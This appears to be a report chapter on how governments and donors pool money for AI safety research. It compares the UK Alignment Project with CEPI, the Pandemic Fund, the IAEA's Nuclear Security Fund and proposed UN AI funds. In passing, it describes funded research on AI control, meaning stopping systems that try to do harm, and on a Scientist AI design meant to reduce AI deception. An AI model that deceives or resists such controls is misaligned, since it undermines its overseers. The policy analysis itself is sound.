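The IAEA can run short of money even though it held €931 million in cash and investments at the end of 2024, more than two years' worth of dues. Much of its wealth was in separate funds for voluntary projects, technical cooperation and a reserve of nuclear fuel. The regular budget fund's liabilities exceeded its assets by €124.9 million, mainly because of health insurance promised to retired staff. As with the Nuclear Security Fund, a large total is a poor guide to how much money the agency is free to use.

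### Are dues still better than gifts?

Dues have some advantages over voluntary contributions. Even in 2025, a bad year, members paid about two thirds or more of that year's dues. Members also still owe any dues they miss, and in 2024 several paid off bills from earlier years. A government that gives nothing to a voluntary fund owes it nothing later. Dues also solve most of the earmarking problem, because members approve one budget and cannot each attach conditions to their own share.

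Dues still leave the IAEA dependent on a few payers, because a formula based mainly on national income makes the largest economies responsible for much of the budget. The same is true of the UN, where the United States and China account for 42% of the regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). The main penalty for late payment is the two-year rule on voting rights, so a government can withhold money for many months with little consequence. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays by the two largest payers "bullying behaviour" and warn that the delays could give those countries undue influence over the agency's priorities. If they are right, paying late can give a large member some of the control that earmarking gives a voluntary donor.

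Governments that have to pay dues can also keep the dues low. Carlson and Tilemann attribute the Western limits on UN budgets in the 1980s to the Geneva Group, an informal group of major contributors. The group later pushed for budgets that did not rise even with inflation, a cut in real terms every year. IAEA members likewise froze the agency's budget for 2026–2027, taking €51 million over the two years out of a proposal that would only have kept up with prices.

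The agency has to ask for voluntary contributions to cover work that its regular budget can't fund. In its 2026 budget, this operating work comes to €159.4 million across all its programmes. Carlson and Tilemann point out that some governments that insisted on low budgets then paid voluntarily for the programmes they considered vital. The system of compulsory dues has therefore led to more of the earmarked giving it is supposed to replace.

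Dues would be most useful to an AI safety fund as a source of modest, flexible core money, with voluntary gifts on top. They would not protect the fund from a large member that decided to pay late. If the fund set dues by the IAEA's formula and both the United States and China joined, it would need enough unrestricted cash to operate for months without nearly half its income.

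## What pooled money goes to AI safety research?

The nearest equivalent to CEPI in AI safety research is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It pays for research on alignment and on control, meaning ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even when it tries to. Three governments support it, along with companies, foundations and investors, and researchers in any country can apply. It has run only one funding round, and in practice it is closer to a British programme with partners than to a fund that several governments own together.

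### Whose money is it?

The project began with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026, new backers had helped add £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million (about $36 million), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

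The announcements put a figure on only three of the contributions.

| Backer | Announced contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Grant |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million | Cloud computing credits |
| Canada | C$1 million (about £540,000) | Grants to Canadian researchers |
| British public bodies | No separate figure | Grants and expert staff |
| Australia | No separate figure | Not specified |
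| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Not specified |
| Anthropic | No separate figure | At least partly computing |
| Foundations and investors | No separate figures | Grants and venture capital |

The British bodies are the institute, the national research funder UKRI, and ARIA, an agency that backs risky research. The entry for Microsoft comes from National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*, and the entry for Anthropic comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

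Foreign governments supply a small part of the project's money. Canada contributed about 2% of the total, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI gave. Australia joined in February 2026, so its money must come from the £12 million added then. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and the other £6.4 million came from Australia, Microsoft and several smaller backers. Even if Australia had supplied all £6.4 million, the two governments together would account for only about a quarter of the project's money, and their real share is probably far lower.

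It is less clear how much of the £27 million is cash. If the total includes Amazon's credits, nearly a fifth of it could be computing time. The project also offers companies venture capital, for which investors receive a stake in the company. Such investments may be useful, but unlike grantmakers, the investors hope to get their money back.

The project's own descriptions of the £27 million also vary. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes the money as already awarded, while *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, uses the phrase "distributing up to £27m". Both can be right, because grants are paid out after they are awarded. Researchers normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. A university that wins £600,000 for a two-year project could have received less than half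 of it by the end of the first year.

### Who chooses the grants?

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants began with a short proposal, which the institute's staff judged on five criteria:

- relevance
- feasibility
- originality
- whether anyone could act on the results
- whether the team could deliver

The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and gave each applicant a "research sponsor", one of its own specialists, who helped improve the plan and budget.

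A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The sponsors did not sit on the panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Sixty projects won funding, about 7% of the original applications. They are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

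The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review applications and score them by its own criteria. This could matter when a company pays for research on the risks of systems like its own. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process. The other companies may also have stayed out of selection, but the application rules did not require them to.

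There is also a possible conflict of interest on the scientific side. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the grants. The advisory board guides the project's research focus, while the selection board chooses the grants, and the institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. The field is so small that excluding every adviser's organisation would rule out some strong applicants. But publishing who sat on the selection board, and who stepped aside for which decision, would make the process easier to trust.

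The joint process lets new funders support proposals that experts have already reviewed. The grants average about £450,000 each, so the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33. OpenAI's money could go straight to more of the proposals the institute had already reviewed, and OpenAI did not have to advertise a programme or recruit reviewers. A government with few AI specialists could do the same, and so fund good projects that it would struggle to identify alone.

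### One fund or several?

Canada did join in this way, announcing a C$1 million contribution to the British institute's project through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation (Government of Canada, 2025). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the money went to four projects, all in Canada. Each gets C$165,000 for a year and may get a second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, so the remaining money could extend only two of the four projects at the same rate.

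CIFAR treats the four as part of its own national research programme. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of the researchers work, also describes the grants as coming from CIFAR. This is parallel funding, as in the Belmont Forum. Canada's contribution apparently could not have funded a proposal from Kenya or Brazil, even if it had been the best one left unfunded in the first round.

The arrangement is politically attractive because funding Canadian researchers is easier to defend in Parliament than paying the British government. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that investing in "these Canadian researchers" would build economic resilience and strengthen the country's position in AI. The IAEA's donors earmark gifts for much the same political reason. The Canadian researchers also receive computing and expert support through the link.

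The rest of the project does not seem to use a single account either. Grant agreements are between the host university and "the funder(s)". The institute recommended lengths of four to six months for projects it pays for directly, and six to 24 months for the project's grants in general. Only some funders accept applications from companies. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, helps administer OpenAI's grant.

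The Alignment Project therefore finds and judges proposals jointly, but its funding is much less pooled. A fund can work well like this while its members agree. The weakness is that no backer has given up control of its money the way CEPI's investors do. If Canada or Microsoft lost interest, it could decline to join another round.

The source of the money also affects who can use the results. Grant recipients own what they invent, and the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project, and the institute warned that work backed by venture capital might involve commercially sensitive information. Most academics will want to publish, so this may rarely matter.

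### What the grants pay for

Some of the projects address practical problems in testing AI. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Suppose an AI model gives dangerous help once in every million requests. If people send it 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Yet a tester who tries 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. By the usual statistical rule, the tester could then conclude only that the failure rate is probably below three in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate. Jiang's project will adapt methods that engineers and insurers use to estimate the risk of rare events from limited data, and apply them to language models.

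LawZero's project is more ambitious. It is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. The system also tracks where its information came from and how trustworthy the source is. LawZero hopes that an AI built this way would have less reason to deceive anyone. The approach depends on whether the written exchange reflects what the components actually compute, and the evidence from other AI models on this is mixed.

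A third project, led by the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about how models are trained. Training adjusts a model's numerical settings until it performs well, but many different settings can work equally well, and developers can't easily predict which they will get. Some may make the model behave badly in situations that the training did not cover. Silverstein and a colleague developed a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The researchers will test the method on larger models and examine whether developers can use it to steer training towards safer results.

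Some winners come from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. One of their questions is how a designer might influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which isn't possible with human employees.

It is too early to say whether the grants were good value, because the institute's descriptions, published in February 2026, cover only plans. Research that started that spring and lasts 18 months would finish in autumn 2027. The range of disciplines still counts modestly in the project's favour, since one of its aims was to attract people who had never worked on alignment. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its grant, saying that outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans, which would be valuable if the companies' current methods stop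 working.

### No second round in 2026

When the British government announced the winners, it said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, the institute repeated this plan on its page for applicants. By August, the institute said on its home page that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Some grant-listing websites still advertised a second round, probably because they had copied the earlier plan.

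The institute does not explain the change on its page. A shortage of good applicants is unlikely to be the reason, because the institute turned down more than 700 proposals in the first round, including 41 shortlisted ones. Supervising 60 projects may have taken up much of its specialists' time, or the backers may not have offered enough new money. Unlike CEPI, the project has no regular replenishment at which donors must publicly decide whether to continue.

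A shortage of British public money is not a convincing explanation on its own. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Some of it may eventually pay for grants to outside researchers, but it is one government's money, and the institute's main job is to test AI models. The same preference for national programmes was visible when the Alignment Project launched. Transformer pointed out then that ARIA was already spending £59 million on its own Safeguarded AI programme, almost four times what the Alignment Project had at the time.

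The institute's other grants are not a real successor. Its Challenge Fund, which is older than the Alignment Project, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to academics and non-profits in Britain and abroad. Foreign researchers can receive the money, but that does not make the fund pooled. In May 2026 Britain also signed an agreement with Australia to share information and do joint research on AI risks (Australian Government, 2026). Joint research does not require pooled money, since each country can pay its own staff.

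### The network of institutes

The AI security institutes of several countries formed an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At the meeting, the United States, South Korea and Australia each announced their own research spending, and private foundations promised some more. The promises totaled more than $11 million, but they were separate commitments, not contributions to a common fund.

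Most of this money was for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices, and ways to detect or label it. Fakes can do serious harm through fraud and abuse, but this research has little bearing on whether people can keep control of very capable AI systems. The American share was to come through USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and covered wider help with AI in poorer countries. The US government dismantled USAID the following year, so some of that money may never have reached researchers.

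The network has been more useful for sharing work. Its members have run joint tests in which several institutes examine the same AI models and compare results, first on general knowledge and performance in different languages, and later on AI agents that carry out tasks. The tests help to find cases where institutes get different results from the same model because they word questions or score answers differently. Each institute contributes in kind, with its own staff and computing. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

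### A shared report with one main sponsor

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has a much wider membership. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD have nominated experts to advise on it. The report reviews existing research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat.

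Many governments contribute experts and authority to the report, while Britain provides most of the organisation behind it. This is a cheap way to reach a shared understanding of the evidence, but it doesn't fund new experiments and it depends on Britain's willingness to continue.

### European research money

The European Union pools its research money more fully than any other case here. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021–2027. Member states finance the EU budget largely through compulsory payments linked to national income. Researchers from different countries apply together, independent experts rank the proposals, and the European Commission pays the winners from the common budget. No member state can restrict its share to its own universities. Countries outside the EU, including Britain, Canada and South Korea, pay to take part in some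 or all of the programme.

Very little of this money is for AI safety research in the sense used here. Horizon Europe has issued calls for work on making AI more reliable and easier to explain, which overlaps with safety, but most of its AI projects aim to develop the technology or apply it in fields such as health and manufacturing. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, came closer to funding safety research in 2025 with a tender worth about €9 million for help assessing severe risks from advanced models, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. That money is pooled because it comes from the EU budget, but it pays contractors to provide services to a regulator and leaves researchers little freedom to choose their own questions.

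Horizon Europe already has a common account, which the Alignment Project lacks, as well as reviewers and legal agreements with countries outside the EU. It could therefore run a large call for alignment research without a new treaty or organisation. Alignment research would have to compete with every other field for a place in the programme, and researchers in the United States, where many alignment specialists work, would usually have to bring their own funding.

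## How large is the gap?

On an inclusive count, CEPI raises about 19 times as much a year as pooled AI safety research, and the Pandemic Fund about 35 times as much. The Nuclear Security Fund raises only two and a half times as much. All three multiples depend heavily on what one counts.

### Counting rules

The choice between counting pledges and counting payments can change the result more than anything else. By 30 June 2025, 34 months after the Pandemic Fund's creation, donors had promised it $2,672 million, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025). They had signed agreements for $2,255 million of this and paid $1,732 million. The unsigned $417 million was a single American pledge. The fund had paid out only $286 million, including its running costs. That is $943 million a year promised or $101 million a year paid out, a ninefold difference.

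The comparison below uses money received where the records show it. For CEPI, it uses the core contributions listed for the 2022–2026 cycle, some of which may not have arrived yet. For the Nuclear Security Fund, it uses the annual allotment, because the IAEA doesn't publish a matching series for receipts. These measures differ, but all of them are closer to money received than summit pledges are.

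Averages over several years are more reliable than single-year figures because donations vary widely from year to year, as the Nuclear Security Fund's erratic allotments show. The Pandemic Fund received $448 million in the year to June 2025, well below its annual average of $611 million, probably because its founding donors paid a lot at the start.

Counting only governments' money barely changes the Pandemic Fund's total, since three foundations supplied 2% of what it had received. The change is larger for CEPI, where private donors have given about 14% of the total since 2017, and larger still for the Alignment Project, where OpenAI alone gave 21%.

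Research and capacity-building funds need separate labels, because the size of a capacity-building fund such as the Pandemic Fund is weak evidence of how much governments will pay for research. The inclusive figures count in-kind contributions at the donor's own valuation, while the strict figures exclude them where possible.

All conversions use the rates of 2 December 2026, when a pound was worth $1.3012 and a euro $1.0839, according to market data published alongside Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026). The choice of exchange rate matters less than the other choices. At the June 2025 rates in the World Bank's report, the Nuclear Security Fund would be about 8% larger in dollars.

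### The annual figures

CEPI's core contributions for 2022–2026 are $1,702 million, or $340 million a year. The Pandemic Fund's $1,732 million over 34 months is equivalent to $611 million a year.

The IAEA reports six Nuclear Security Fund allotments for 2019 to 2024, which total €241 million, an average of about €40 million ($43.5 million) a year.

For AI safety, the only substantial entry is the Alignment Project's £27 million. The project opened in 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so this one round has to cover both years. That averages £13.5 million ($17.6 million) a year.

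The table applies two rules. The loose rule accepts any joint call for proposals and counts money and computing credits from every kind of donor. The strict rule counts only recurring cash from at least three governments.

| Fund | Mainly pays for | Loose rule, per year | Multiple of AI safety | Strict rule, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI | Research | $340 million | 19 | About $294 million |
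| Pandemic Fund | Capacity | $611 million | 35 | About $599 million |
| Nuclear Security Fund | Capacity | $43.5 million | 2.5 | Up to $43.5 million |
| Pooled AI safety research | Research | $17.6 million | 1 | Zero |

The strict figure for CEPI assumes that governments provided the same share of its funding in this cycle as they have overall since 2017. The strict figure for the Nuclear Security Fund is a maximum, because some of its donors are not governments.

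The Alignment Project fails the strict rule mainly because it has not recurred. Three governments do support it, if Canada's parallel grants count. Under the strict rule, pooled funding for AI safety is zero, so the ratio of CEPI's funding to it is undefined. The dollar difference hardly changes, at $323 million a year under the loose rule and $294 million under the strict one. The difference is the better number to quote, because one British decision not to hold a second round can change the ratio from 19 to undefined.

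An intermediate rule would count governments' money even if they gave it only once. If the £27 million includes Amazon's credits, subtracting those credits and OpenAI's grant leaves £16.4 million, or $10.7 million a year. Governments gave less than that, because the remainder also includes money from Microsoft, Anthropic and several foundations. Under this rule, CEPI is at least 27 times as large.

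The AI total stays far below CEPI's under any reasonable method of counting. A more generous count could include the European Commission's €9 million tender for help assessing severe AI risks. Spread over two years, the tender raises the AI total to $22.4 million a year and lowers CEPI's multiple to 15.

AI safety's donors are not unusually poor or reluctant, so that does not explain the gap either. Britain, Canada and Australia, the three governments behind the Alignment Project, have signed agreements to give the Pandemic Fund about $129 million, according to the World Bank's list of contributors. That is nearly four times what the Alignment Project has raised from all donors. Canada's latest agreement with the Nuclear Security Fund is worth more than four times its contribution to alignment research.

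### How nuclear security differs

Governments, companies and foundations put together £27 million (€32.4 million) for alignment research in one round of the Alignment Project. The Nuclear Security Fund spent almost the same amount, €33 million, in 2024.

If the Alignment Project's backers repeated that round every year, the project would be larger than the Nuclear Security Fund by one measure, since the fund spent an average of about €26 million a year from 2020 to 2024. It would still be about a tenth the size of CEPI and 6% of the size of the Pandemic Fund. In the year to June 2025, the Pandemic Fund earned $77 million from investing its unspent cash, more than twice the Alignment Project's entire budget.

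Compared with nuclear security, AI safety mostly lacks continuity and a wide group of paying states. Forty-eight IAEA members have contributed to the Nuclear Security Fund at some point. A permanent organisation runs the fund, and its staff can plan next year's training before this year's money runs out. Researchers who want a second alignment grant have no scheduled date to apply for one.

### Published estimates and their mistakes

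Writers on catastrophic risk have often tried to compare total spending across risks, including national and private money. These estimates measure something different from the table above, and many contain errors large enough to change their conclusions.

*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put annual US government spending on biosecurity at $88.2 billion. A commenter pointed out that this was a five-year White House funding request, which Congress had not approved. The commenter preferred a figure of $23 billion for 2023 from the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank, and concluded that the US share of worldwide government spending was about 25%, not 90%.

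The correction may also contain a mistake. If $88.2 billion was 90% of the world total, other governments spent about $10 billion. If the American figure is $23 billion instead, the world total is about $33 billion and the US share is about 70%. The commenter's 25% can be right only if the world total came from a separate source that did not include the $88.2 billion.

Estimates of AI safety funding usually start from grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* takes this approach and cites an earlier estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Adding up grants leaves out the safety researchers whom AI companies employ directly. This mattered less when foundations paid for most of the work, but the method gets less reliable as the companies grow.

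Fast growth also makes it risky to extrapolate from part of a year. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates 2026 giving through Longview, a group that advises large donors, from a running total on its website. The total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the bulletin doubles the increase to get $354 million for the year. Longview directed a little over $60 million in 2025. Its giving may have grown almost sixfold, but a single large gift in the spring would produce the same jump, and doubling would count that gift twice.

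The uncertainty is wider for nuclear risk. Informal comparisons have used a range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for work to reduce nuclear risk, against about $80 million for AI safety, which makes nuclear spending 13 to 125 times as large. The order can reverse when only charitable money is counted. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* puts philanthropic funding for nuclear security at perhaps $30 million in total, which is less than the IAEA's fund alone and probably much less than philanthropists now give to AI safety.

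Broad labels also make funding easy to miscount. Britain's October 2026 plan assigns £415 million to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Of this, £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute, and the rest is for defending against cyberattacks and biological threats. Counting the full £415 million as AI safety funding would overstate the plan's contribution to AI safety more than threefold, and the biological part might be counted again under pandemics.

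### Is equal spending the right target?

There is no good reason to think every catastrophic risk deserves the same budget, so the gap is not easy to interpret. A better principle is that the last dollar spent on each risk should prevent the same amount of expected harm. The harm a dollar prevents depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, and on how much the dollar reduces the risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones tries to work out what reducing AI risk is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of US GDP per head. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during COVID-19 to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

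Five percent of US GDP, around $1.5 trillion a year, is the calculated value of removing the risk altogether, so it should not be read as the missing budget for AI safety. Jones says the right amount to spend depends on whether spending works, and he told Stanford GSB (2026) that the unknowns rule out an exact figure. A commenter raised the same objection to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post whose title refers to a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, and asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys.

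But even very weak effects would justify much more than governments now pool. If a research programme removed one thousandth of a 1% risk, that would be worth $100 to each American by Jones's method, or about $34 billion for the whole country. It is hard to show that a programme would achieve even this much. Similar arithmetic supports spending far more on pandemics, so we can't use it to decide how the two budgets should compare.

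Research costs also differ. CEPI awarded up to $23.4 million for one chikungunya vaccine, enough to pay for about 40 average Alignment Project grants. Vaccine developers need factories and trials with thousands of volunteers, while a mathematician working on alignment may need only a salary. Alignment could therefore make good use of a much smaller fund than CEPI, at least until its researchers need to run large experiments on the most advanced models, which would steeply raise computing costs.

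National programmes also complicate the comparison. Britain's new funding for its own institute far exceeds its pooled spending on alignment, but funding for pandemic preparedness is mostly national too. CEPI's $340 million a year is about 1.5% of the $23 billion estimated for US biosecurity in 2023. Governments pool a small part of what they spend even where pooling is well established, so a low pooled total for AI doesn't by itself mean that they neglect the problem.

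A more practical measure of the gap is the good work that went unfunded. The Alignment Project turned down 41 proposals that it had shortlisted. Funding all of them at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18.5 million ($24 million). Some were presumably not good enough, but a larger, permanent fund would also attract applicants who didn't bother with a one-off call. As a first target, $24 million is easier to defend than CEPI's budget, because reviewers have already read the proposals it would pay for.

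## What do the larger international AI funds pay for?

The UN wants $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI, about 85 times what the Alignment Project has raised. Other joint initiatives have announced hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of this money is meant for access, meaning the computing power, data, skills and models people need to use AI and adapt it to their own purposes. Funding access is popular among governments, but so far outsiders can trace little cash paid in for it.

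### The UN's Global Fund for AI

The idea for the fund came from an advisory body that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up in 2023. In September 2024 its members recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). They thought no existing fund was large enough. The UN's own funds also had little expertise in AI and could not always pay organizations other than UN agencies.

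That same month, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology policy. They asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, but did not agree to create the fund. The UN tracks this request on a page called *Objective 5.9*, where the only milestone is the submission of a report. Guterres submitted the report in July 2025, and the UN marked the milestone as completed, although no one had paid into a fund.

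In the report, Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few AI specialists and usually no AI strategy. (In 2024, 59% of all member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.) Countries in tier 1 have some basic computing in universities or government and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming.

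The fund's main purpose would be to move countries from tier 0 to tier 1 by giving them what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This consists of skills, computing, data, models that someone else has already trained, a national strategy and links with other countries. A health ministry with this capacity could take a freely available model, adapt it to a local language and test it in a few clinics, without having to build a large model of its own.

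Guterres expected the minimum to be about the same size everywhere, at least at first. If 40 countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get $75 million, three times the largest single-country grant in the Pandemic Fund's third round. That is a lot for a small island state but little for a country with 100 million people and frequent power cuts.

The report put the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion, spent over two to four years. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, or from somewhat less than CEPI raises to more than twice what the Pandemic Fund raises. A steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would run the fund, and independent experts would assess the proposals.

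Guterres also suggested that the fund could be temporary, with an exit strategy for when it met its goals. This is hard to reconcile with his point that AI skills need constant updating and therefore "ongoing investment". A country could reach tier 1 in 2029 and slip back a few years after the grants ended.

### What has happened since the report?

In his September 2025 speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres promised to begin consultations on the fund soon. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, the top of the report's range. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In Shanghai that July, he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according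 to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

On 23 November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for it.

No government appears to have announced a contribution. The person asking for the money chose the $3 billion figure, and no donor has promised any of it, so it is not comparable to what CEPI or the Pandemic Fund has raised.

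### Where would the money come from?

Guterres expected ordinary contributions from governments and foundations to be the fund's main source of money. But public budgets are tight, so much of his report is about other sources.

A group of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. A company that handled $500 billion of these transactions a year would give $50 million to $250 million annually. To raise $3 billion over four years, the group would have to handle $1.5 trillion of these transactions a year at the higher rate, or $7.5 trillion at the lower one.

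Guterres's precedent is Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. But France and several other countries made that charge compulsory, whereas a technology company could refuse to join the AI fund or drop out after a bad year. Even though it is compulsory, the ticket charge has raised only about $130 million a year, and at that rate the AI fund would take 23 years to reach its target.

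**Cryptocurrency exchanges** and similar services could likewise donate a small part of each transaction. Trading rises and falls sharply with prices, so the income would be a poor match for regular costs such as salaries.

The fund could make a grant while a development bank lends money for the same project. The fund could then support more work with the same money, but the country would have to repay the loan. The fund would also be tempted to claim credit for every loan, as the Pandemic Fund does with its co-financing.

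**Bonds.** Donors would sign binding promises to pay over many years, and investors would provide the money up front. If Norland promised $10 million a year for 15 years, its $150 million in payments would raise about $111 million now at 4% interest. The other $39 million would go to investors as interest.

Bonds of this kind nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years. They suit vaccines well because immunising a child sooner can prevent a death. They may suit data centres less well, although Guterres thought they would work there too. The buildings and power supply may last for decades, but AI chips become outdated within several years, so Norland's taxpayers could still be paying for computers long after they fell out of use.

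In a **debt swap**, a creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI. This could help a government that is short of dollars, since it can pay local staff in its own currency. But a government that must spend $50 million on AI to cancel a $50 million debt does not have an extra $50 million to spend. If it would not have repaid the debt anyway, the swap could leave it with less money for everything else.

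**Investment in local companies.** Grants would cover some of the risk of investing in AI businesses in poorer countries, and international funders could package local banks' AI loans for investors so that the banks could lend again. Guterres expected this to work only in countries that already had the minimum capacity, which rules out the places where the fund would start.

The report also covers how to spend the money. The fund could pay in stages as countries reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. Meaningful milestones are hard to choose. For example, the report counts a German training course for officials as a success, claiming that more than 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A country normally has one such strategy, so the figure presumably counts many people who worked on the same document,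 and it doesn't show that any of the strategies did any good.

None of these options includes AI safety research. Safety comes up mainly in the description of minimum capacity, which is meant to allow "safe experimentation" and help officials write rules about AI's risks. Guterres later listed "safety standards" among the gaps his report would narrow, after computing power, data, research, education and training. Regulators who can apply safety standards are useful, but developing good standards requires safety research.

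### Current AI and the Shanghai organisation

Current AI is further along than the UN fund because it launched with pledges. France hosted the launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the backers included foundations, Google and the software company Salesforce. Nine other governments, including Germany, India, Kenya and Chile, supported it. The founders announced $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years.

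The founders described the fund's purpose as "public interest AI". This means opening up useful data in fields such as health and education, paying for open-source tools, and measuring AI's effects on society and the environment. Some of this overlaps with safety research, since open tools can help outsiders inspect an AI system, but the founders did not set out to solve alignment or prevent a loss of control.

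The $400 million is 16% of the goal, about the same share as CEPI has raised in new money for its current round. The total combines promises from governments, foundations and companies, so it doesn't show how much of the money governments promised. Supporters of the initiative did not necessarily give it cash. The total at launch also doesn't show how much money has arrived or been paid out in grants.

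The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* also stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States and Britain did not sign it. One of Britain's complaints was that the statement did too little to address national security, so a focus on access can also deter governments.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the newest of the three. China proposed it in 2025 to help countries cooperate on developing and governing AI, with particular attention to poorer countries. It launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. No budget appears to be public. Until the organisation publishes its members' contributions, we can't tell whether it pools money from its members or mostly spends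 China's.

| Initiative | Headline sum | What the sum represents | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | A target, with no known pledges | Basic AI capacity in poorer countries |
| Current AI | $400 million | Pledges from public and private donors | Open data, tools and accountability |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None found | No published budget | Cooperation on AI development and governance |

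Some regional announcements have involved even larger sums. In early 2025, a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, and the European Union launched a plan for €200 billion of AI investment, most of it from private investors. Guterres warned in his report that several such announcements did not clearly identify who would pay.

### Why access attracts so many governments

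Access funding has obvious recipients, and they can lobby for it. By the time of the New Delhi summit, 14 countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, India and Vietnam, had nominated institutions for a UN network on AI capacity-building, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By July, more than 20 had. A minister can open a computing centre and name the university that will run it, whereas people protected from a disaster by an alignment researcher may never know it.

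These recipients also have votes in the UN General Assembly. Guterres's report counts 92 UN members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states, nearly half of the Assembly. Many of them are new to discussions on AI. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. Unsurprisingly, capacity and infrastructure were recurring themes at the Dialogue.

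Companies have commercial reasons to support access to AI. Guterres argued in his report that neglected regions would become "new markets" once they had AI infrastructure, and suggested that companies could offer services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A company that donates computing credits to a ministry may gain a paying customer when the credits run out. At the Barbados summit in November, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread more quickly, especially in poorer countries.

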